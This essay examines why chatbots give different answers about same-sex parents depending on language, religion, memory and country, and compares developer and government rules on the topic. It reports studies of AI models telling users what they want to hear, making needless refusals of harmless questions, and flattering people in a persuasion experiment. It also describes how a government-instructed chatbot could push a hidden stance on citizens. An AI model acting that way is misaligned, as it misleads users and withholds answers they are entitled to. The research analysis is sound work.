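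In a second, more convincing experiment, the team strengthened or weakened an internal signal linked to refusal, and could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. When they removed the signal, the model gave the answer its probabilities had favoured. So a model can refuse a question about gay people even when it has an answer available. But GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals on sensitive questions, so this may be less of a problem in newer commercial models.

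Translating the questions into Arabic, Persian or Turkish reduced refusals when the model had to imagine being from the country, but increased them when it had to say how an average person there would respond. Zahraei and colleagues think this could be because safety data is mostly in English, but they did not measure the languages in that data. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that a model may have read too little text in a language to recognise a harmful request in it.

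*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless prompts that looked risky, in English and five Asian and Middle Eastern languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced usefulness more than in English, and in many cases it also gave less protection. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that refusal training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

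Uneven safety training should therefore make answers differ more in refusals and warnings than in stance. A Thai speaker who asks whether two fathers can raise a child might get a needless refusal, while another user might get the model to insult gay parents more easily in Thai than in English. Polish and Czech refusals should be similar, whatever Poles and Czechs think of same-sex parents.

### Agreeing with the user

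Models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training rewards agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

In one test, a user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The table shows how often the model chose the position that matched the user's beliefs, leaving out unclear answers.

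| Model | Before post-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models agreed with the user more than 70% of the time before any post-training. This makes sense for a program that predicts text, since people who describe conservative beliefs usually go on to express conservative opinions. In SmolLM3, the rest of the agreement came from fine-tuning. In OLMo 3, more than half of the increase came in a final round of reinforcement learning, after preference training. Yang and colleagues are right that preference training is not the main source of agreement in these models, but the stage that matters most depends on how the developer trained the model.

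If a model tends to agree with its users, its answers would shift whenever it knows or can guess their beliefs, in any language. A conservative Muslim would get a less supportive answer about same-sex parents, and a member of a church that marries same-sex couples would get a more supportive one. The 2024 experiment included only the first kind of user. Bard's answers changed with religion but hardly at all with country. Agreement would produce this pattern if Bard treated religion as the better clue to a person's beliefs, but a guideline telling the model to be gentle with religious users could also have produced it.

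### Memory and personalisation

Stored memory lets a model use clues from old conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, then compared the personal advice several models gave with and without information from those conversations. A short memory profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more agreeable and Claude Sonnet 4's 33%, while GPT 5.1's advice did not change significantly.

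Some of this may have little to do with information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after a long synthetic conversation unrelated to the student. But political explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude for 45%.

The shift may also be larger for conservative users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared the wording of ChatGPT's answers and found the closest match between its answers to a user with no stated views and its answers to one whose custom instructions expressed typical Democratic views. If the default answer already supports same-sex parents, the chatbot's memory of a liberal user would change it less.

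Some researchers treat this kind of adaptation as a success. *LUCid* (2026), a test of personalisation, scores an answer as a match if it fits the likely norms of the user's religion, including norms on sexuality and family roles. Training a model to score well on such a test would teach it to vary its answers about same-sex parents, although there is no evidence that any company has done so.

If memory is the cause, two accounts should get different answers to the same question even when neither user mentions religion in the current chat, and the difference should disappear when both turn memory off. Language can still confound this comparison. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes cases in which changing the language altered the answer even though the user's stated identity stayed the same. A Mexican living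 in Sweden might get one answer in Spanish and another in Swedish from the same account.

### Rules for one market

A company can also add rules for a single country, through hidden instructions, a filter that replaces certain answers, or extra training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that two Russian products, YandexGPT and GigaChat, refused very often when asked in Russian. Both sometimes gave what looked like prewritten refusals, which suggests a filter or a rule for the home market. But some refusals in the study came from models that lacked information about the politician.

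Training can have a similar effect without a filter. *R1dacted* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to answer questions on some topics related to China that Western models did not refuse. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), these restrictions persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on R1's output, so at least part of the cause is in the model itself.

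A filter on same-sex parenting would probably produce abrupt refusals or the same stock sentence for every user in that market, whatever their religion. Running a downloaded copy of the model without the filter should restore the answer. If the company had trained the restriction into the model, the refusals would remain. These studies concern politics, so they do not show that any company restricts answers about same-sex parents this way.

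### Finding the cause in commercial chatbots

Studies of chatbots' answers to LGBTQ+ questions have not identified why the answers diverge in any commercial system. In the 2024 experiment, every prompt was in English and every connection ran through the United States, so neither language differences nor location-based filters can explain why support roughly halved for religious users. ChatGPT may have been agreeing with the user or following a guideline about respecting religion. It may also have learned associations between Islam and homosexuality from English text.

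Outside researchers could separate some of these explanations by adding a test user who identifies as a conservative Muslim and says that gay couples should be allowed to adopt. If ChatGPT mainly agrees with users' stated opinions, this user should get a supportive answer. If the religious label itself lowers support, the answer should be less supportive than the one given to a user who states the same opinion without mentioning religion.

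To trace the cause further back, researchers would need saved copies of the model from each stage of training and a breakdown of its training text by language and topic. They would also need the fine-tuning examples, the raters' guidelines and countries, and any hidden instructions or filters used in each market. They could then ask the same questions about same-sex parents at every stage, in several languages and with different user profiles. The stage where the answers first diverge would suggest a cause, which researchers could test by retraining a copy with only that factor changed.

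Researchers can already do much of this with OLMo 3, because its developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. But the results might not hold for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, since even the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested became agreeable at different stages of training.

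## What rules have developers and governments set?

OpenAI and several other developers publish rules for how they want their models to behave, so anyone can check a chatbot's answers against them. Some governments have written rules too. Hardly any of these rules mention same-sex parents, so a reader has to infer what a chatbot should say on the subject from general rules on contested questions, local law and discrimination.

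### Sam Altman's limit

In January 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news outlet Axios at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he expected future products to give different answers to people with different values, and possibly to people in different countries (*Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways*). As an example of what OpenAI would not accept, he described a country that said "all gay people should be killed on sight", which he called "well out of bounds". In less extreme cases, he said, another culture might accept things he personally rejected, and a company that makes tools had to be "somewhat uncomfortable" with some of their uses.

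The interviewer asked whether a model might answer differently in different countries because of each country's values. Altman replied that answers would differ between users with different values, and called the issue of countries "somewhat less important".

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to where OpenAI does business or to what ChatGPT says. A second article, Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, presents the killing example as a reason to stay out of a market, which OpenAI would do only in extreme cases. Altman added that many governments have different beliefs from OpenAI's but still share "enough common ground" with it. On that reading, OpenAI could do business in a country that imprisons gay people, and what ChatGPT tells users there would be a separate decision. If the limit applies to answers instead, it rules out endorsing murder and leaves almost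 everything else open. Under either reading, Altman's example does not settle what ChatGPT should say in countries that criminalise gay sex or bar same-sex couples from adopting.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Axios that one set of values was unlikely to be acceptable worldwide. She wanted companies to be more open about how they choose values, especially when they operate in countries known to violate human rights.

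### Tone may change, facts may not

In May 2025, OpenAI announced a programme called OpenAI for Countries, promising partner countries help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture" (OpenAI, 2025). The company hoped to start with ten projects.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes locally relevant AI as AI that uses local languages and accents, respects local laws and reflects "cultural norms and values". For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, however, the company makes a narrower promise that localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts".

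Under this rule, ChatGPT could answer a Nigerian in Yoruba, use Nigerian examples and choose gentler words than it would for a Swede, but it would have to give both the same account of how children of same-sex couples fare. The word "balance" matters because an answer can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. For example, the rule would forbid ChatGPT from telling the Swede about the Dutch school records and the Nigerian only about the Regnerus survey.

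The promise covers the moral part of the question less clearly. In 2024, Bard gave far more space to other people's hostile views when the user was an Orthodox Christian. Such a passage states a fact about what some Christians think, but it isn't evidence about parenting, so a developer could plausibly argue that adding it doesn't change the balance of facts about the children.

OpenAI also promises to tell users when the law has forced ChatGPT to leave something out or add something. Each affected response should state what type of information was omitted or added and why, without revealing what was omitted. For example, if a country banned favourable information about same-sex parents, a user who asked how children fare in these families would learn that ChatGPT had withheld research findings because of that law.

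### The exception for local law

The February promise rests on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can change them for a particular product. Developers and users cannot.
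- Developer instructions come from whoever builds a service on the model.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation. The Model Spec also sets some defaults at this level, which users and developers can override, but only explicitly.
- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and a hint from the context is enough to override them.

Under OpenAI's rules, localisation in its consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Through this exception, a law can change the balance of facts in ChatGPT, because an answer that omits the favourable studies has a different balance even with a notice attached. The December 2025 version of the rules, which was current when the localisation statement came out, contains the same exception. The statement does not repeat it, so someone who read only the statement could conclude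 that no government can change that balance.

The Model Spec section "No topic is off limits" says that the model should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial. But that section is a guideline, the lowest rank of rule in the document, so the limit on localisation does not protect it. A localised ChatGPT that avoided the subject of gay parents would break this section without breaking the promise about localisation. OpenAI would have some trouble defending that, since the Model Spec also lists refusing to discuss controversial topics as a way of steering users, which it forbids.

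### What the objectivity rule requires

The OpenAI rule that matters most for questions about same-sex parents is "Assume an objective point of view", a user-level default. For a factual question, the model should give the positions with the strongest scientific support. For a moral question, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". However, it should clearly say that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

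The first half is easy to apply. If someone asks whether children with two fathers do worse at school, ChatGPT should report the research and its limits, whoever is asking. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That should help with a question such as "Why do children of gay parents do so badly?", which assumes something the evidence doesn't support.

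Whether two men should be allowed to adopt is harder to classify. OpenAI's examples of contested questions include euthanasia, taxes on the wealthy and affirmative action, and adoption by gay couples looks most like those. But the Model Spec also tells the model not to feign neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, to which the model should answer yes. Someone who regards a ban on gay adoption as plain discrimination will think the adoption question calls for the same direct answer, or even falls under the human rights exception, and the rule gives no test for deciding which category applies.

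Another phrase in the rule could make answers depend on local opinion. When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants the model to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but it does not say whose acceptance counts. Most Swedes but few Nigerians regard same-sex couples as equally good parents. If acceptance is measured in the user's country, ChatGPT could give supporters of gay adoption most of the space in Sweden and very little in Nigeria and still follow the rule. If it is measured worldwide, users in both countries should get the same mixture. The text allows both readings, though the second fits better with the February promise.

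The rule is clearer about users who mention their background. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and "I am a Conservative Muslim" is not an instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity should not change silently. ChatGPT should give an Islamic view of adoption if the user asks for one, but a user who only mentions being Muslim should get the ordinary answer, perhaps in a different tone.

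ChatGPT's answers in the 2024 experiment fell short of that standard, because its explicit support for gay people roughly halved when users gave a religion. OpenAI published its first Model Spec a few months after the experiment, so the answers did not break a rule that existed at the time. Following the rule today would not necessarily restore the lost support, because the rule asks ChatGPT to take no stance on moral questions with anyone. A model that followed it might give the Muslim user the same answer as before and everyone else a less supportive one.

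### The version of October 2026

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organised around values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The objective point of view remains a strong default. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and found the highest-level prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same.

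Two additions to OpenAI's Model Spec could still affect answers about families. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms.

Memory could easily make ChatGPT's answers less objective. If ChatGPT remembers that a user goes to a conservative church, it might reasonably explain adoption law without assuming the user wants to adopt with a same-sex partner, but it should not assume the user wants to hear that gay couples make bad parents. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using context to adjust without overgeneralising, and quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

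The default on social norms is more ambiguous. "Relevant social norms" might mean only ordinary good conduct, such as discretion about private matters, or it might also mean the norms of the user's society, which in Nigeria include strong disapproval of same-sex parents. The objectivity default favours the first reading for the model's own stance, since adopting local disapproval would mean guessing a user's view from where they live.

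Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A question about gay adoption from a user in a country that bans favourable discussion of it would be a good example of a difficult case, because the rules on law, honesty and objectivity all apply.

Models may also fail to follow written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully match the new version of its Model Spec, and wrote in March that the document usually describes behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months. It has released tests based on the Model Spec and reports that newer models comply better overall. But an overall score could rise while answers about gay parents still varied with the user's religion.

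### What a government version would lack

Several of these protections apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages developers and organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require them to. The table compares the two cases under the October 2025 text, assuming that a government runs its version the way an ordinary developer would.

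| Protection | OpenAI's consumer ChatGPT | A version run by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation | Applies | Applies |
| Notice when local law forces an omission or addition | Applies | Applies |
| Objective point of view | Localisation cannot override it, except to comply with the law | The government can override it with an explicit instruction |
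| Easy access to safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
| Openness about the important rules behind answers | Promised | Encouraged |

The loss of the objectivity rule matters most. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct response under the Model Spec is an unqualified no, followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A family ministry could apparently instruct its chatbot to oppose adoption by same-sex couples, and a citizen who asked for the chatbot's opinion would have no way to tell that the government had chosen it.

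The government would still face some limits. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception, so the government could lose its account if it instructed the chatbot to invent studies showing harm to children. The Model Spec also limits outside customisation wherever users expect objectivity. That mainly means consumer ChatGPT, but an official information service might also qualify. The bans in the first row could apply in a severe case, such as a chatbot that helped officials identify gay parents. It is unclear whether telling every user that gay couples are unfit parents would count as "scaled exclusion", which OpenAI also bans.

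The notice about legal omissions is stronger than the February statement suggests. The statement lists it among the promises for consumer products, but the Model Spec puts it in a system-level section, "Comply with applicable laws", which covers local deployments generally. A government could not turn the notice off, but OpenAI could, because its own messages can override system-level rules.

However, the chatbot has to tell users what it has left out only when a law requires the omission, such as a law forbidding favourable information about gay parents. If officials just instruct the chatbot to argue against gay adoption, nothing in that section requires a notice. A government that wanted to influence opinion quietly would therefore do better to give an instruction than to pass a law.

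OpenAI says users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That works only where people can get the ordinary ChatGPT and know that it differs from the official one. It may not work well for schoolchildren, who tend to use whatever their school provides. OpenAI is piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia under ChatGPT Edu, its service for educational institutions, and this probably counts as "encouraged". There is no sign of a problem in Estonia, which allows joint adoption, and the announced changes concern the curriculum and teaching methods. A similar arrangement in a country that bans favourable material would be a much harder test.

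### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localisation statement, the news outlet Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, on a planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

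OpenAI officials told Semafor on the record that the version was for use by the UAE government. People Semafor did not name said the model would be adapted to the local dialect and political outlook and might also follow local limits on speech, but the details were still under discussion. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. None of the sources described how the finished product would answer questions about gay people.

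The article mentions gay rights in connection with the ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI planned to keep offering in the UAE. That version would work much as it does elsewhere, but where Emirati law prohibits certain content, it would tell users about the restriction. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. The example does not describe an existing notice in the UAE.

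The imagined message also differs from the one OpenAI's Model Spec requires, in which the model tells the user what it has left out and why. Calling the request illegal blames the user, and a gay teenager who read that might reasonably worry about having asked. It would also overstate the law, since a ban on promoting LGBTQ+ content need not make it illegal to ask how children of two mothers do at school. A cautious company could easily withhold more than the law demands.

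For the reasons above, the government version would have fewer protections, and the way it is built could also make changes to its views hard to detect. According to Albergotti, OpenAI adjusts an existing model through post-training because training a new one for each country would cost too much. The Model Spec's levels of authority cover instructions given in a conversation. If post-training had taught the model a government's view of the family, there might be no instruction to find, and outsiders could detect the change only by comparing the model's answers with those of the ordinary ChatGPT.

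OpenAI also has financial reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and Semafor reported that Altman was seeking another $50 billion. This doesn't show that OpenAI would relax its rules for an investor, but the rules leave several important decisions about a government version to OpenAI, and outsiders would have little way to check those decisions.

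### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leads to a similar answer on same-sex parents, though Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Anthropic compares Claude's role on contested questions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on both sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive political topics.

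Anthropic applies this reserve mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. Claude should therefore tell a religious conservative what research has found about the children of same-sex couples, then set out the moral arguments on adoption without taking a side. Companies that build on Claude can adjust some of these defaults.

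Under the constitution, Claude should also act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This could support giving more attention to Nigerian views when answering a Nigerian, or equally to the views of gay Nigerians, who are part of that diversity and would strongly object to an answer built around majority opinion. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised model the company might train, so a version for a government could raise some of the same questions as OpenAI's.

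Google and Meta have published less detailed commitments. Google's guidance for its Gemini app favours presenting several viewpoints on contested political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Both policies suggest a two-sided answer on gay adoption, but neither specifies whether each side should get as much space in Stockholm as in Lagos.

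### Government rules

The United States has a neutrality rule only for AI that the federal government buys. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

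The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, and lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it objects to. It does not mention same-sex couples or adoption. A federal chatbot that accurately reported the research on the children of same-sex couples would meet the order's truth requirement, even if some officials disliked the findings. A chatbot that added, unasked, that every state should welcome gay adopters might violate the neutrality requirement, but only if the developer had deliberately built in that judgment. Intent would often be hard to prove, because Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary example conversations can shift a model's stance without anyone planning it. The order does not cover the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that Americans use at home.

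China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, including chatbots. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content, such as material that endangers national security. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination on grounds that include ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health. Sexual orientation is not on the list, although the list is open-ended.

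These measures neither forbid nor protect favourable answers about families with two mothers. The official core values include both harmony and equality, so a cautious company might avoid the subject for the sake of harmony, while a bolder one might cite equality as a reason to answer. Because providers are responsible for what their chatbots generate, they will often consider it safer to avoid the subject.

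Russia's law comes closest to dictating an answer. A 2013 law banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" to minors, including the idea that such relationships are socially equal to traditional ones. In December 2022, Russia extended the ban to audiences of any age, in the media, advertising, books, films and online. Organisations can be fined up to 5 million roubles. In November 2023, the Supreme Court declared what it called the international LGBT movement extremist.

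A Russian chatbot that said same-sex couples make equally good parents would come very close to asserting the idea the law forbids. Legislators had publishers and broadcasters in mind, and it is debatable whether a private reply to one person's question counts as propaganda, but a company facing large fines has little reason to test this. Its chatbot could decline to answer or only describe the law. It could also avoid trouble with the authorities by reporting only negative findings, which would be worse for the user than a refusal because the user could mistake them for a summary of the research. The known refusals by YandexGPT and GigaChat concern politicians, so they don't show how a Russian company would handle questions about families.

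Governments can also support their own models instead of regulating foreign ones. Albergotti notes that the UAE has tried for years to develop models that are good at Arabic and reflect its culture and values, but that only the United States and China can currently build the most capable models. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain launched an Arabic chatbot, Humain Chat, in August 2025 and advertised it as fluent in both the language and Islamic culture and values.

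That description allows many different answers about same-sex parents. A chatbot fluent in Islamic values could explain what most Muslim scholars teach about marriage and still report accurately how children of two mothers fare. It could also present the religious teaching as if it settled how the children fare, or refuse to discuss such families at all. A Saudi user who already knew the teaching would learn something new only from the first answer.

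## Should a model follow the norms of the user's society?

Humain markets its Arabic chatbot on the idea that a chatbot should fit the society it serves, and many people with no commercial interest agree. Applied strictly, this idea would require a model asked whether two men should be allowed to adopt to give the majority view in Sweden to Swedes and the majority view in Nigeria to Nigerians. Few writers defend exactly that position. They make broader claims about who should choose a model's values, but those claims support less than they seem to on a question like adoption.

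### The case for local norms

One argument for following local norms is based on consent. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose values on people who never agreed to them. Citizens of a country that settled its adoption law through its own parliament and courts could fairly resent a chatbot that keeps telling them the law is wrong.

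In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney, a researcher at IBM, compares the companies behind closed models to "metropoles", the colonial powers that ruled from abroad. Colonial rule changed what colonised peoples believed about right and wrong, and Varshney thinks companies repeat this when they train a model on Western moral philosophy and treat the result as universal. Even a goal like "harmless" doesn't specify who is being protected. Varshney draws on earlier work by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, who warned that metropoles have the power to impose their norms and shut out alternatives.

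Varshney wants a model's values to come from the communities that use it, which requires open models that those communities can afford to retrain. One example is UlizaLlama, which the organisation Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text and on questions about health, farming and other local subjects. By this argument, a ChatGPT that OpenAI localises for Nigeria is not much of an improvement, because an American company still decides which Nigerian values count. (IBM belongs to an alliance that promotes open models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.)

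Others care more about whether the model is useful. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against giving everyone a "Silicon Valley default" and cites work by Tao, Masoud and their colleagues on fitting models to particular cultures. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that can adopt only one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. A Nigerian pastor writing a sermon on marriage wants help writing it rather than a debate about its content.

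A final worry is that everyone will end up hearing, and perhaps saying, the same things. Sorensen and colleagues regard human diversity as worth protecting for its own sake and argue that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. There is some evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), as summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), found that Indian authors who wrote with AI suggestions described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

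### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues set out three ways for a model to respect disagreement. They would produce very different answers about same-sex parents.

A model that follows Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On adoption by two men, the model would give the arguments for and against. The term comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.

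The views a model presents would depend largely on which population is counted and how much support a view needs to be included. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could use polls to set a minimum level of support. In the World Values Survey, 8.9% of Nigerians agreed that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, and 9.8% of Swedes disagreed. If the minimum were 10%, a Nigerian user would hear only the case against this claim and a Swedish user only the case for it. If it were 5%, users in both countries would hear both cases.

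The definition also allows factual mistakes, since wide agreement alone can make an answer "reasonable". If many people in a country believe that gay couples' children do badly at school, the model might present this belief as one view among several. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each answer has.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully take on a given perspective. When asked, it can give a Catholic view of adoption by two men or describe how a gay Nigerian father might see the matter. The definition doesn't specify who chooses the perspective. A user can choose it by asking, but a company could also use this ability to answer according to a view it has guessed from the user's location. OpenAI's localisation policy does not allow changing the facts that way.

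The perspective also has to be accurate. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels lead to stereotypes, and "Nigerian" is a broad label. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may change its answer in response to a perspective without representing it faithfully. A model that gives harsher answers whenever someone mentions Nigeria is reacting to the word, and may not be representing Nigerians' views accurately.

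Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as the population does:

*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the group. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who would give it. If 1,000 Nigerians asked such a model whether same-sex couples make equally good parents, it would tell about 89 of them yes and 864 no. Among 1,000 Swedes, it would tell about 745 yes and 98 no. This makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to answer a person because each user's answer would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulations and similar uses. They also note that the model would give common opinions most often even when they are harmful, and ask which population a general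 product like ChatGPT ought to match.

None of the three kinds of pluralism requires a model to give everyone in a country the majority's answer. An Overton model would normally include dissenting views, a steerable one could express them on request, and a distributional one would sometimes give them as its answer. A chatbot that opposed gay adoption in its answers to every user in Nigeria would be imposing, within one country, the kind of uniformity that pluralists object to.

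### What people in five countries chose

The World Values Survey does not cover what people want from a chatbot. A team led from Meta asked 15,000 people about this for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples designed to represent each country. The work is better known as Community Alignment, the name of a dataset released with it. That dataset is separate from the survey and contains 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers.

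Each person in the survey saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four short answers. Two answers leaned toward opposing values, a third balanced them, and the fourth was the ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most of the sets of answers contrasted traditional with secular values, or survival values (economic and physical security) with self-expression. The others covered individualism or views of gender roles, marriage and family.

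Zhang and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 1 on the two main contrasts, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values, then scored 21 models' own answers to the same requests. People in every country were spread widely, with most near the middle and a substantial number in each corner. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values. They took the models' lowest score on each contrast and found that only 41% of people were at or above both. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

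This is good evidence for the complaint that a few companies set the defaults, but much weaker evidence for sorting users by country. On these requests, the two contrasts explained none of the differences between countries, while people within each country differed a great deal. A model adjusted to the average Indian would therefore have suited many Indians no better than before.

The 41% figure needs careful reading because the main analysis excludes every case in which a person preferred the ordinary Llama answer. People preferred it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The team excluded these cases because the Llama answer usually shared the values of one of the other three, which gave that side two entries. But the exclusion also removes many cases in which people were happy with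 what a model normally writes. They may have liked its wording more than its values, though, and it was least popular in India, the country least like Silicon Valley in most respects.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that countries looked alike because the requests were not political. Their results cover only the two main contrasts, so they don't show what people wanted on marriage and family. Swedes and Nigerians, who weren't surveyed, would surely differ more over gay adoption than Italians and Brazilians did over productivity tips.

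The models seemed able to express other values. When the researchers asked one model at a time for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. So a user who wants a traditional answer may only need to ask for one, but they would have to know that other answers are available.

### Do chatbots change people's minds?

Some people fear that chatbots will make everyone think alike, or that a localised chatbot would harden prejudice against gay people. Both fears depend on whether chatbots can change opinions. A fair amount of evidence suggests that they can, at least for a while.

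In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group chatted about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had much the same effect, which is consistent with concerns about uniformity.

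However, opinions did not converge. Views moved slightly further apart after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group, and Democrats and Republicans remained about as far apart as before. Views had moved closer together when other Americans discussed the same proposals in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material and questions experts. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in similar directions in both settings, so some of the chatbots' influence may be ordinary learning.

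A model's own leanings can influence users even when nobody assigns it a position. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far. The experiment had 616 participants, including a control group that did not talk to the model. When GPT-4o had no assigned position, it moved opinion in a pro-feminist direction. When the researchers assigned it one, people moved towards that position, and they moved further when it was pro-feminist. The model flattered almost everyone, but the flattery had no visible connection with how much people changed their minds.

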